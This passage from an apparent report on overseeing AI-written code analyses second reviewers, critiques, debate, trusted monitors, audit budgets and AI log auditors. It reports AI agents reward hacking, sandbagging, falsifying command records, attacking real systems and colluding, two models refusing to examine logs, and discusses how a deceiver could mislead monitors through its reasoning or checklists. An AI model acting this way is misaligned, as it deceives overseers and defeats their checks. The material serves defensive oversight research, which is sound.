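Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tried to measure the benefit of choosing a second reviewer unlike the first. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6, according to the experiment's logs) wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Two reviews by that model found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85.

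This is weak evidence that the gain came from the difference between the models. On the 145 errors where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could be chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer on this material.

The records are also partly unverified. Song is the only author and reused reviews from his earlier work. For the same-model reviews, he had transcribed findings but no original output to check them against. He excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. A program decided which errors each review had found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It compared the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have undercounted the errors found by the same-model reviews, many of which were in English.

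The size of the gain also depends on which runs one compares. Three same-model runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the published comparison uses the run that found 56. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and same-model pairs found 30% to 43%. These errors are closer to accidental defects than to sabotage.

*CyberDual* gives better evidence for using a second company's model, because the defects in the study were planted to escape review and a program determined each result by running the code. But the models ran in different harnesses with different budgets, so the 69% applies to a particular combination of model and tools.

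### What another opinion costs

The results so far count only misses, and adding reviewers always looks good by that measure. But an overseer who rejects a change whenever either reviewer objects also acts on both reviewers' false alarms. *CyberDual* did not measure how often its reviewers rejected good changes, so we don't know how many more good changes the overseer would have rejected in reducing misses from 14.3% to 4.4%.

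In this example, two reviewers each check the 10,000 changes from earlier, ten of them sabotaged. Each reviewer catches 90% of the sabotaged changes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The table compares rejecting a change when either reviewer objects with rejecting it only when both do. The correlated case assumes *φ* = 0.3 for misses and for false alarms.

| Rule | Bad changes caught, of 10 | Good changes rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
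|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Either objects, independent errors | 9.9 | 974 | 1.0% |
| Either objects, correlated errors | 9.6 | 832 | 1.1% |
| Both object, independent errors | 8.1 | 25 | 24% |
| Both object, correlated errors | 8.4 | 167 | 4.8% |

When the reviewers' errors are correlated, the first rule catches fewer bad changes than the overseer might hope, and the second rule is affected more. If both reviewers flag a change, the chance that it is bad is about one in four when their errors are independent, but about one in twenty when the errors are moderately correlated, because the same harmless code tends to alarm both reviewers.

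The second reviewer's marginal value has to be measured at an equal false-alarm rate. The overseer could instead have told the first reviewer to be stricter until it rejected 832 good changes. Under the usual signal-detection model, that reviewer alone would then catch about 9.4 of the ten bad changes. Adding the correlated second reviewer raises this to 9.6, so its marginal value is about two percentage points, not the six it appears to be when false alarms are ignored.

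Adding reviewers also gives the overseer more findings to read. In SecPRBench, Grok 4.6 alone reported 3.1 findings per change, while the three best models together reported 9.8 and caught 31 more of the known flaws. That is roughly 57 additional findings for each additional known flaw. Going from three models to eight raised the total to about 20 findings per change, with nearly 700 additional findings for each additional known flaw. These figures exaggerate the waste, because many findings are probably duplicates and some describe other real bugs, but a weak overseer still has to sort through them all.

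Reading only the first finding in each report reduces the overseer's work. Among reports that found the known flaw and for which the grader recorded its position, about 75% listed it first. The overseer would miss the flaw in the other quarter, and a deceiver might well be able to add a more conspicuous problem that would be listed first instead.

### Critiques

A *critique* is a written account of possible flaws that the overseer receives with the work. The overseer still judges the work, using the critique to decide where to look. This can help because recognising a flaw is often easier than finding it. That was true for Guo and colleagues' small reviewers once somebody told them what a patch was missing.

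Much of the early interest in critiques of code came from 2024 work by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise programs, partly by having people insert bugs into code and describe them. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. Models are now much stronger, and the main question is whether a judge can tell which of their findings to believe, rather than whether they can find bugs.

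A critique also changes what the judge looks at. In another experiment from 2024, Tufano and colleagues had expert developers review code, some of them starting from an AI-written review. Those developers concentrated on the places the AI review flagged. They reported more minor issues than developers who worked without it, but no more serious ones, and they didn't save time. Current AI models are stronger, but the change in attention doesn't depend on that. A reviewer who follows a list of plausible minor problems has less time to find a serious one that isn't on the list.

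This matters most when the critique is wrong about where the problem is. In *CyberDual*, GPT-6-Sol's misses were mostly repairs in the wrong place. In about nine in ten of those cases, GPT-6-Sol never mentioned the planted code in its report, so a judge who relied on the report would have had no reason to look at that code.

Agreement between critics can make this worse. In a change to PCRE2, a text-matching library, Opus 4.8 and GPT-6-Sol both rejected the code. They found and fixed the same real bug in a neighbouring part of the library but left the planted defect in place. In a change to the image library OpenEXR, both models strengthened code near the defect but did not remove the defect itself. An overseer reading either pair of reports would have seen models from two companies agree on a diagnosis, which normally looks like good evidence.

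Experiments that score only the final decision cannot detect when a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that oversight research has mostly tested whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they identify the actual error. Their collection includes more than 1,200 model-written arguments about proposed solutions to Python problems, with experts' notes. One part contains only arguments that correctly call a solution right or wrong but get the error wrong. A judge who believes such an argument is scored as correct on the verdict despite having learned something false about the program.

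### Debate and consultancy

A critic can allege a flaw without having to answer objections. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. For a code change, one might argue that it is safe to merge and the other that it contains a defect. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent can attack them. If so, the judge could reach the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

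Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, where the judge hears from a single expert, the consultant. In most experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so a capable and honest consultant is usually right.

Experiments published in 2023 and 2024 favoured debate over consultancy with assigned answers. In one of them, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed with stronger consultants more often, whether or not the consultants were right, which made the judges less accurate. Recchia and colleagues note that stronger debaters instead made the judges more accurate.

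Open consultancy is harder to outperform than assigned consultancy. An open consultant chooses which answer to argue for, so a judge who always accepts its answer is right as often as the model is. With an assigned consultant, that judge would be right only half the time. In their study of confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model acting as an open consultant.

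For an overseer worried about deception, though, assigned answers may be the more realistic test. A deceiver deliberately defends the wrong answer whenever it has planted a defect, and is right about everything else. Neither version of consultancy quite matches that pattern. An overseer who simply trusts such an author can have excellent overall accuracy while catching none of the planted defects.

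Recchia and colleagues tested a very short form of debate with 192 people. The participants answered difficult questions after talking freely with a language model, and half of them first read model-written arguments for both possible answers.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People who talked with the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |

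People who hadn't read the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone, while those who had read them came close to matching it. An extended version of the study, also by Recchia and colleagues, reports that the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones that matter to an overseer. The protocol still gave no overall advantage.

Neither side in the debate could reply to the other, and nobody had trained the model to debate. The model's errors were accidental, and the questions were not about code. These results therefore provide little evidence about a full debate, in which each side can expose a weak answer by questioning it.

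### Judges who look for confirmation

A judge normally sees the author's answer before forming an opinion of it. People tend to favour information that supports what they already believe (*confirmation bias*) and to trust a machine that is usually right.

In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The 106 participants spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

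Participants' research had some value, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no contradiction would be good evidence only if a non-expert's search were likely to turn one up when the answer was wrong.

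Half of the participants also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its own answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for participants without the list and 75% for GPT-4 itself. Experts examined the lists for the questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

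A deceiver who writes the list of things to check could leave out the one that would expose the defect, and working through the list would then make the overseer more confident. An author who answers a reviewer's questions could mislead the reviewer in the same way. An overseer should therefore get the list from someone other than the author, or write it before seeing the author's explanation.

Earlier research had looked more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues later examined the transcripts for the factual questions and found that people sent more messages in conversations that ended in a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than in those that ended in a correct one (4.5). Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't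 prove that talking did harm.

It suggests that the results were good because people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This works well as long as people know some things that the model doesn't. If an overseer is weaker than the author in every respect that matters, this strategy amounts to accepting whatever the author submits.

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce confirmation bias, including showing arguments for the alternative, as in the short debate, and delaying the machine's answer until the person has looked at the other evidence. For code, such a delay would mean reading the diff and running the code before opening the author's summary. None of the experiments here tested that order on planted defects.

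### When an argument helps a judge who can't check it

An argument is evidence of a defect only to the extent that a critic is more likely to produce it about defective code than about sound code. The judge's odds that the change is defective should be multiplied by

P(argument | defective) ÷ P(argument | sound).

If a critic can always find something convincing to say, the ratio is close to 1 and its argument should not change the overseer's view. SecPRBench gives a rough estimate of the ratio for a bare objection. GLM 5.3 reported at least one problem in 99.6% of the flawed changes and 97.4% of the repaired ones, a ratio of 1.02. For GPT-5.6 sol, the figures were 85% and 60%, a ratio of about 1.4. The repaired changes may contain other real bugs, so the true ratios could be higher, but an objection alone is clearly poor evidence of a particular flaw.

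The content of the objection can be much better evidence if it includes something the judge can check. Suppose a critic says the seating program assigns two tables to 25 guests, who need three. The judge can run the program with 25 guests and count the seats. Even a judge who could never have found the error can confirm it in a minute, whether or not the critic is honest.

The author might reply that another part of the software adds a table for the remaining guests, and the judge may not know whether to believe this. In a debate, the critic can then ask for the line that adds the table, and the author either produces it or can't. Each exchange narrows the disagreement until it concerns one line or one input. A weak judge has a chance of settling a question that small, and an experimenter can check whether the judge settled it for the right reason.

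This favours the critic of defective code over its defender, because the critic needs only one input that makes the code fail. The advantage disappears if the critic can't find the defect, and SecPRBench suggests that sometimes no available model will find it. The advantage is also smaller for access-control and business-rule flaws that depend on what users are allowed to do, because the debaters can agree on what the program does and still disagree about whether it should.

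Arguments may still help a little when the judge can't check anything. When two debaters with opposed aims agree on a point, the judge has some reason to accept it, because either would have gained by exposing the other's mistake. When they disagree, the judge can only go by how convincing each one sounds. A capable deceiver is likely to sound convincing, and the experiments with consultants suggest that stronger models sound more convincing.

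Some researchers try to train models to give answers that others can check. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model writes a solution and a weaker one judges it, and the training rewards solutions whose reasoning the weaker model can follow correctly. *FindTheFlaws* includes material for testing whether this also works on harder problems. An overseer who buys a finished model can't control its training, but can still refuse changes whose justification contains nothing to check.

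### A reviewer that shares the author's aims

Correlated errors are unintentional, but a second reviewer could also notice the defect and deliberately not report it. This is a particular concern if the reviewer is another copy of the model that wrote the code, because the two copies probably have the same aims.

The published measures of correlation don't cover this risk. Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes, not shared intentions. In *CyberDual*, the three reviewing models also acted as authors, but as reviewers they followed instructions to find defects and had no stake in what another copy had planted. The high catch rates there show that the models can find planted defects, but not that a model would report one that served its own ends.

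Ordinary tests of the reviewer wouldn't reveal the problem either. A reviewer that protected only its allies' work could report every honest mistake and every defect the overseer planted as a test. It would build a good record and then approve a harmful change from an ally.

A rough calculation shows how much this possibility should count. Suppose there is a 10% chance that GPT-6-Sol shares the author's aims and would stay silent, and otherwise it catches 69% of what Sonnet 5 misses, as before. The expected joint miss rate is then

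0.143 × (0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1) ≈ 5.4%,

only a little worse than 4.4%. If it certainly shares those aims, the rate returns to 14.3%, as if there were no second reviewer, and the overseer now has an approval that looks independent.

The same arithmetic can justify choosing a weaker reviewer. A reviewer that catches only 40% of Sonnet 5's misses but would never protect the author is the better choice if the stronger reviewer is more than about 42% likely to stay silent.

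## Monitoring by a trusted, weaker model

If every strong reviewer might share the author's aims, an overseer can use a weaker reviewer that probably doesn't share them. A *trusted monitor* is a model that the overseer believes would not hide a defect on purpose. The usual arrangement has four steps.

1. A stronger, untrusted model does the work.
2. The monitor reads every output and scores how suspicious it looks.
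3. People *audit*, or closely examine, the outputs that score above a threshold.
4. The overseer accepts the rest.

Because people's time is limited, the overseer decides what share of outputs they can audit, called the *audit budget*, and sets the threshold to match.

### An audit budget of 1%

Suppose again that 10,000 changes arrive and ten are sabotaged. People can audit 1% of them, or 100 changes. If they picked those 100 at random, they would have about a one in ten chance of seeing at least one sabotaged change.

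Suppose a monitor catches 90% of sabotaged changes at a 5% false-alarm rate, like the reviewer in the base-rate example. At that threshold it flags about 509 changes, five times as many as people can audit. The overseer has to raise the threshold until the monitor flags only 100. Under the usual signal-detection model, those 100 still include about seven of the ten sabotaged changes.

The table compares this monitor with a weaker one, which catches 64% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

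| Audit budget | Changes audited | Sabotaged changes among them, better monitor | Sabotaged changes among them, weaker monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| 2% | 200 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 500 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 7.6 |

People using the weaker monitor would have to audit almost eight times as many changes to see the seven that the better monitor finds with a 1% audit budget. The monitor's ability matters more when the budget is small, because people audit only the changes it ranks highest.

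The overseer can find the threshold by scoring a sample of past outputs and choosing the score that 1% of them exceed. This is difficult if the monitor uses only a few different scores, as the language-model judges in *PyINE* tended to. If it gives its top score to 3% of outputs and people can audit only 1%, they can't use the scores to choose which third to audit.

A 1% budget is also too small to catch every case of a common problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, such as falsely claiming a review agent's approval. With a 1% budget, even a perfect monitor could flag at most half of the sessions with either problem for human review.

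At a large AI company, even 1% of transcripts can be far too many for people to read. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for cases in which a model had broken into real computer systems during a test. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then read. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

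An earlier, much smaller search missed one of the four. It covered about 141,000 transcripts that an AI agent had helped select, and the selection left out a group that also had internet access. A monitor can only score the outputs it receives, so an overseer should check that the monitor receives all of them.

### The people who do the audits

The figures in the table hold only if people recognise every sabotaged change they audit, and reviewers in the reading experiments often missed flaws. Auditors do have more reason for suspicion, because with the better monitor and a 1% budget, about one in 14 of the changes they audit is sabotaged, compared with one in a thousand overall.

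People can add a great deal at this stage. When Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models planted as saboteurs, the automated auditor alone exposed only one. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored as most concerning but had not interpreted correctly in its report.

People can also dismiss a correct alarm. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes a review that flagged more than 10% of the tasks Anthropic uses to train its models for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives and left the flawed tasks in use. Warnings can also be slow to check. In a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz described comments that looked wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour of investigation. At an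 hour each, the 100 audits in the example would take one person two and a half weeks.

### The cost of choosing a model you can trust

An overseer usually trusts a monitor because it is smaller, older or better tested than the model it checks. A small model is less able to plan a deception and carry it out without obvious mistakes. People have had longer to notice bad behaviour in an older one. Tests of a weaker model are easier to believe because it is less likely to recognise them as tests. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, recognised far fewer tests than Opus 4.6.

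The same qualities tend to make the monitor worse at its job. On SecPRBench's accidental flaws, the detection rate would be about 20 percentage points lower for an overseer who trusted GPT-5.6 sol but not its successor. The loss could be larger with planted defects. If the monitor doesn't recognize a flaw and scores it no higher than ordinary code, that flaw has about a 1% chance of being audited under a 1% audit budget.

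Experiments in AI control generally find that trusted monitors catch many attempts at sabotage, but fewer when the monitored model adapts to them.

Letting a weak monitor reason before scoring may not make up for its lack of ability. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors that reason first with monitors that score immediately. It measures them by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. For the small model Gemma 4, reasoning required 49 to 80 times as much output and raised the AUC by only 0.013 to 0.036. The harmful cases involved people misusing AI systems, and reasoning may help more in code review.

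The benchmark also shows why a low false-alarm rate on ordinary work can be misleading. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary harmless traffic, one monitoring method flagged 80% to 96% of cases in which the model had refused a harmful request. A code monitor could similarly flag many harmless changes to security-sensitive code, which would use up much of the audit budget.

Trusting a monitor means trusting its intentions, but a trusted monitor can still be wrong. It reads text written by a more capable model, and that text may persuade it of something false even when nobody meant the text to mislead.

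### What the monitor may see

A monitor could read only the finished change, or it could also see the commands the author ran, the author's written reasoning and the rest of the repository. It could also run its own checks. More material often helps, but how much it helps depends on the kind of material.

When checking code, weak monitors seem to gain most from the results of independent checks. In Guo and colleagues' study, for example, small reviewers gained most from official test results. A capable reviewer that chooses what to read also benefits from access to the repository.

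The monitored model's reasoning is harder to use. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and it can reveal a purpose that their actions don't. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compares monitors with and without access to this reasoning. Access improved detection when an agent openly mentioned a hidden task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its commands. The paper's main monitors still use only the agent's actions, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the model is doing.

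How much worse a monitor does without seeing the model's reasoning depends on the task. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small models that pass their input through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only actions did much worse overall than monitors that saw the reasoning or all messages. For one model, the action-only score was about 96% on a task involving legal judgments and about 4% on tasks involving health and safety.

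Anthropic found that reasoning can also make a monitor much worse. It tested a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor on the transcripts of three incidents in which Anthropic's models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it was shown the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it was not. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted.

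The opposite happened with an unreleased research model whose reasoning described the harm the model was causing. The monitor flagged that incident when it could read the reasoning, but not when it was given only the instructions, commands and results. However, an overseer who always showed the monitor the reasoning would probably have missed the other incident.

Scoring each transcript both ways and auditing it if either score is high would have caught both incidents. It would also flag more harmless work, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the two versions, so we don't know which approach would be best with a fixed audit budget. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in these incidents, so there is no sign that the model was writing for the monitor. A deceiver that expected its reasoning to be read could write it to persuade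 the monitor that its actions were harmless.

It also matters when the monitor checks. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its internal coding agents' commands and reasoning after each session, and sends suspicious cases to people. A review after the session is often soon enough to catch a bad code change, which does little harm until somebody merges it, but it may be too late for a command that deletes data.

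Anthropic also has a monitor that checks each action before it takes effect. In Anthropic's tests on the same incidents, it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks it may have missed so many of the research model's actions because it was instructed not to block legitimate cybersecurity exercises, which this attack closely resembled.

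### OpenAI's choice between more catches and fewer false alarms

OpenAI's code reviewer accepts a lower catch rate so that programmers will keep reading its comments. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(checking) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm),

where each *C* is a cost. *C*(saved) is the harm avoided if the comment is right, *C*(checking) is the human effort of verifying it, and *C*(false alarm) is the further damage if it is wrong. Rearranging this shows that a comment is worth making if its probability of being correct exceeds

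[*C*(checking) + *C*(false alarm)] ÷ [*C*(saved) + *C*(false alarm)].

For example, suppose checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm does further damage equal to 20 minutes' work. If the bug would waste 40 minutes, the comment is worth making only if it is at least 50% likely to be right. If the bug would cause a failure that takes 100 hours to repair, a probability of 0.5% is enough.

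OpenAI's preference for fewer false alarms therefore makes sense for everyday bugs, but the same formula supports a much lower threshold for flagging sabotage. However, both kinds of warning go to the same programmers, who may stop reading them if 199 out of 200 are wrong. An overseer could avoid this by sending sabotage warnings to separate auditors with their own budget. OpenAI lets individual projects adjust the balance between false alarms and missed problems through written instructions.

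When the company trains models to write code, it makes the opposite choice and has automated checks look for as many mistakes as possible, because a false alarm doesn't take up a programmer's time. These checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real changes often has to guess what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both purposes, since a model trained to satisfy it might learn habits that make later review less effective.

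Checking code can take much less computation than writing it. In one experiment, OpenAI's reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs while using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. But when researchers cut the reviewer's computation, its catch rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it didn't measure bugs that both people and the reviewer miss.

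This reviewer is not a trusted monitor, because OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. To look for signs that the model is lenient toward its own work, the company compares how people respond to its comments on model-written and human-written code. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that the model wrote by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% for human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but they acknowledge that no clean direct measurement exists. A reviewer that reported honest mistakes but not planted defects could produce the same figures.

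They also consider over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Auditing 1% of them would require more than a thousand human audits a day.

### How reliably AI audits agents' logs

An agent's log records its commands, their results and often its reasoning. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how well AI auditors detect misbehaviour in such logs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had collected the logs from models' attempts at its test tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of them for *reward hacking* (cheating to get a good score) and *sandbagging* (hiding an ability).

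The auditors included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one log, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass. Its written reasoning described the edit, and every auditor caught the hack.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to examine the logs. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt would probably have worked. An overseer should still treat any output that a monitor refuses to examine as unchecked.

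Researchers had planted most of the sandbagging cases, typically by telling a model to sabotage a task and then removing the instruction from its written reasoning. But nobody had designed the cases to get past these auditors. METR had also labelled the logs by October 2025, so the newest auditors were probably more capable than the models they audited. A weak overseer is less capable than the model it audits, so its catch rates should be lower.

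Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable when it is important to catch nearly every case. For example, if 200 of 10,000 sessions are bad, an auditor that catches 80% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones will flag 160 bad sessions and 490 good ones. People then have to audit 650 sessions to find those 160, and the other 40 bad sessions are missed.

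To estimate how common the problem is, nobody has to sort the real alarms from the false ones. If the auditor flags a share *f* of all sessions, the share that are bad is

(*f* − *F*) ÷ (*H* − *F*),

where *H* is the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 2%, which is correct. But the estimate depends on knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. If the overseer believed it was 6%, the result would be about 0.7%. This makes the method much less useful for rare sabotage, where the bad cases may be fewer than the uncertainty in the number of false alarms. It also needs a catch rate measured on similar behaviour, and a deceiver's behaviour may not resemble anything in the test set.

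### METR's AI analysts

In August 2026, investigators of a real incident had to rely on AI auditors with unknown error rates. The month before, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to find out what had happened.

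The investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million message board entries. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents. This used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but short extracts were hard to understand without context, so they had to accept much of the agents' analysis.

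Wijk and colleagues describe three weaknesses in this approach. The investigators' agents made errors and poor judgements, some of which the investigators did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its account of that agent's reasoning may have been too charitable. Finally, the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model that was itself under investigation.

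Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But people could not have read that much material in six days, and they say the agents helped them understand the incident dramatically faster. A commentary in Semafor treats the case as a real-world test of using AI against rogue AI and says it "came up short". The case does show that the investigators lacked an analyst that was both capable and trustworthy, though they still established a good deal with the agents they had.

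Agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler cases. A monitor that reads a falsified record can reach the wrong conclusion even if its reasoning is sound.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, show in a theoretical model that rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which outputs people will audit. If an agent can erase the evidence, the overseer has to make misconduct less rewarding or concealment harder, because more intensive auditing alone may lead undeterred agents to hide their misconduct better. An overseer should therefore keep logs where the monitored model can't edit them.

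## Which tools to put first when the author is adversarial

Few overseers have the resources to use every tool on every change. When authors adapt to the checks, the overseer should judge each tool by how much it raises the worst-case catch rate. If the authors are honest, the best tool to use first is the one that catches the most of the mistakes they tend to make.

### A tool's value against an author who adapts

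Suppose an overseer groups the places where an author could hide a flaw, by kind of error or by part of the software, and estimates the catch rate in each group. A tool's *worst-case marginal value* is how much adding it raises the lowest of these catch rates, with the false-alarm rate held fixed.

In this invented example, the overseer can buy tool X, tool Y or both.

| Tools in use | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Average | Lowest |
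|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tools | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70.0% | 50% |
| Current tools and X | 99% | 90% | 50% | 79.7% | 50% |
| Current tools and Y | 90% | 70% | 75% | 78.3% | 70% |
| Current tools, X and Y | 99% | 90% | 75% | 88.0% | 75% |

Y helps more than X against this deceiver, although X raises the average rate by 9.7 percentage points and Y raises it by 8.3. The deceiver will put the flaw in place 3, where X does nothing, so X's worst-case value is zero. Y improves place 3 by 25 points, but it raises the lowest rate by only 20 because place 2 then becomes the weakest.

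Once the overseer has Y, adding X raises the lowest rate from 70% to 75%. A tool that is worthless as the first choice can be worth adding second, so the overseer should recalculate after each addition.

Not every deceiver knows the catch rates, and the average is the right measure for one who chooses a place at random. Suppose a share *s* of deceivers know the rates and the rest choose at random. X is then worth 9.7 × (1 − *s*) points, and Y is worth 20*s* + 8.3 × (1 − *s*). Y is better if *s* is more than one in 16.

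The same contrast appears in research on protecting buildings and other sites. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares defences against chance events with defences against terrorists. A defender with limited resources should concentrate them on the sites where they have the greatest effect when the threat is chance, but spread them to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is a strategic opponent.

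The worst-case measure, the lowest catch rate in any place, depends on how finely the overseer divides the places. All eight models tested on SecPRBench missed the same 23 flaws. If each flaw were its own place, the lowest catch rate would be zero no matter which of those models the overseer added, so they would all look worthless. The places should be divided about as finely as the author's knowledge allows, because a deceiver may know that reviewers are poor at catching access-control flaws without knowing which particular flaw will get through.

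### What extra review costs

Overseers also have to weigh a tool's value against its price. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best figures on this. In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. The paper's benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,800 review tasks, with 1,000 from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private repositories at one large company.

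For each task, the researchers took a bug that people had confirmed and found the pull request that introduced it. An agent reviewed the pull request without being told that it contained a bug. Three language models judged by majority vote whether any of the agent's comments described the known bug. In half of the open-source tasks, human reviewers had caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the rest, people found it later.

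The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the open-source bugs within its first five comments. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, identified 47.7%. The table compares some ways of spending more on a review, counting only the first five comments and averaging costs over both kinds of bug.

| Reviewer | Bugs caught by people before merging | Bugs found by people later | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
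| GPT-5.6 sol, standard prompt | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 sol, asked to be comprehensive | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |
| Three reviews by GPT-5.6 sol, combined | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews by GPT-5.6 sol, combined | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
| Claude Opus 5, standard prompt | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked to be comprehensive | 79.9% | 62.4% | $3.18 |

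Prompting the agent to explore and report more gained up to 5.8 percentage points at 1.10 times the cost, with the largest gain for Claude Opus 4.8. Combining five reviews gained 4.7 points at 5.55 times the cost. For GPT-5.6 sol, the better prompt gained slightly more than the five reviews did and made the review about 10% cheaper. The same prompt did not help Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews.

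If we treat the two kinds of bug as two places to hide a flaw, every reviewer in the table does worse on the bugs found later. With GPT-5.6 sol, the better prompt raises the catch rate on those bugs by 5.0 points, and running five reviews raises it by 4.6. Switching to Opus 5 raises it by 15.2 points for an extra $1.20 per review. An overseer with that choice should switch models before paying for more reviews from the old one.

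All of these bugs were accidental. Every change contained one, so CRBugBench has no false-alarm rate, though the five-comment limit does restrict how much a person has to read. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged three vague or impossible to find from the available material, so a perfect reviewer would probably score somewhat below 100%.

The agents spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching, and only about 8% running code. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews, commented on it in 80.2% and correctly diagnosed the bug in 56.2%, so more reading would fix few of the misses. In a task from the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was meant to do. Running the condition could have shown that it behaved differently.

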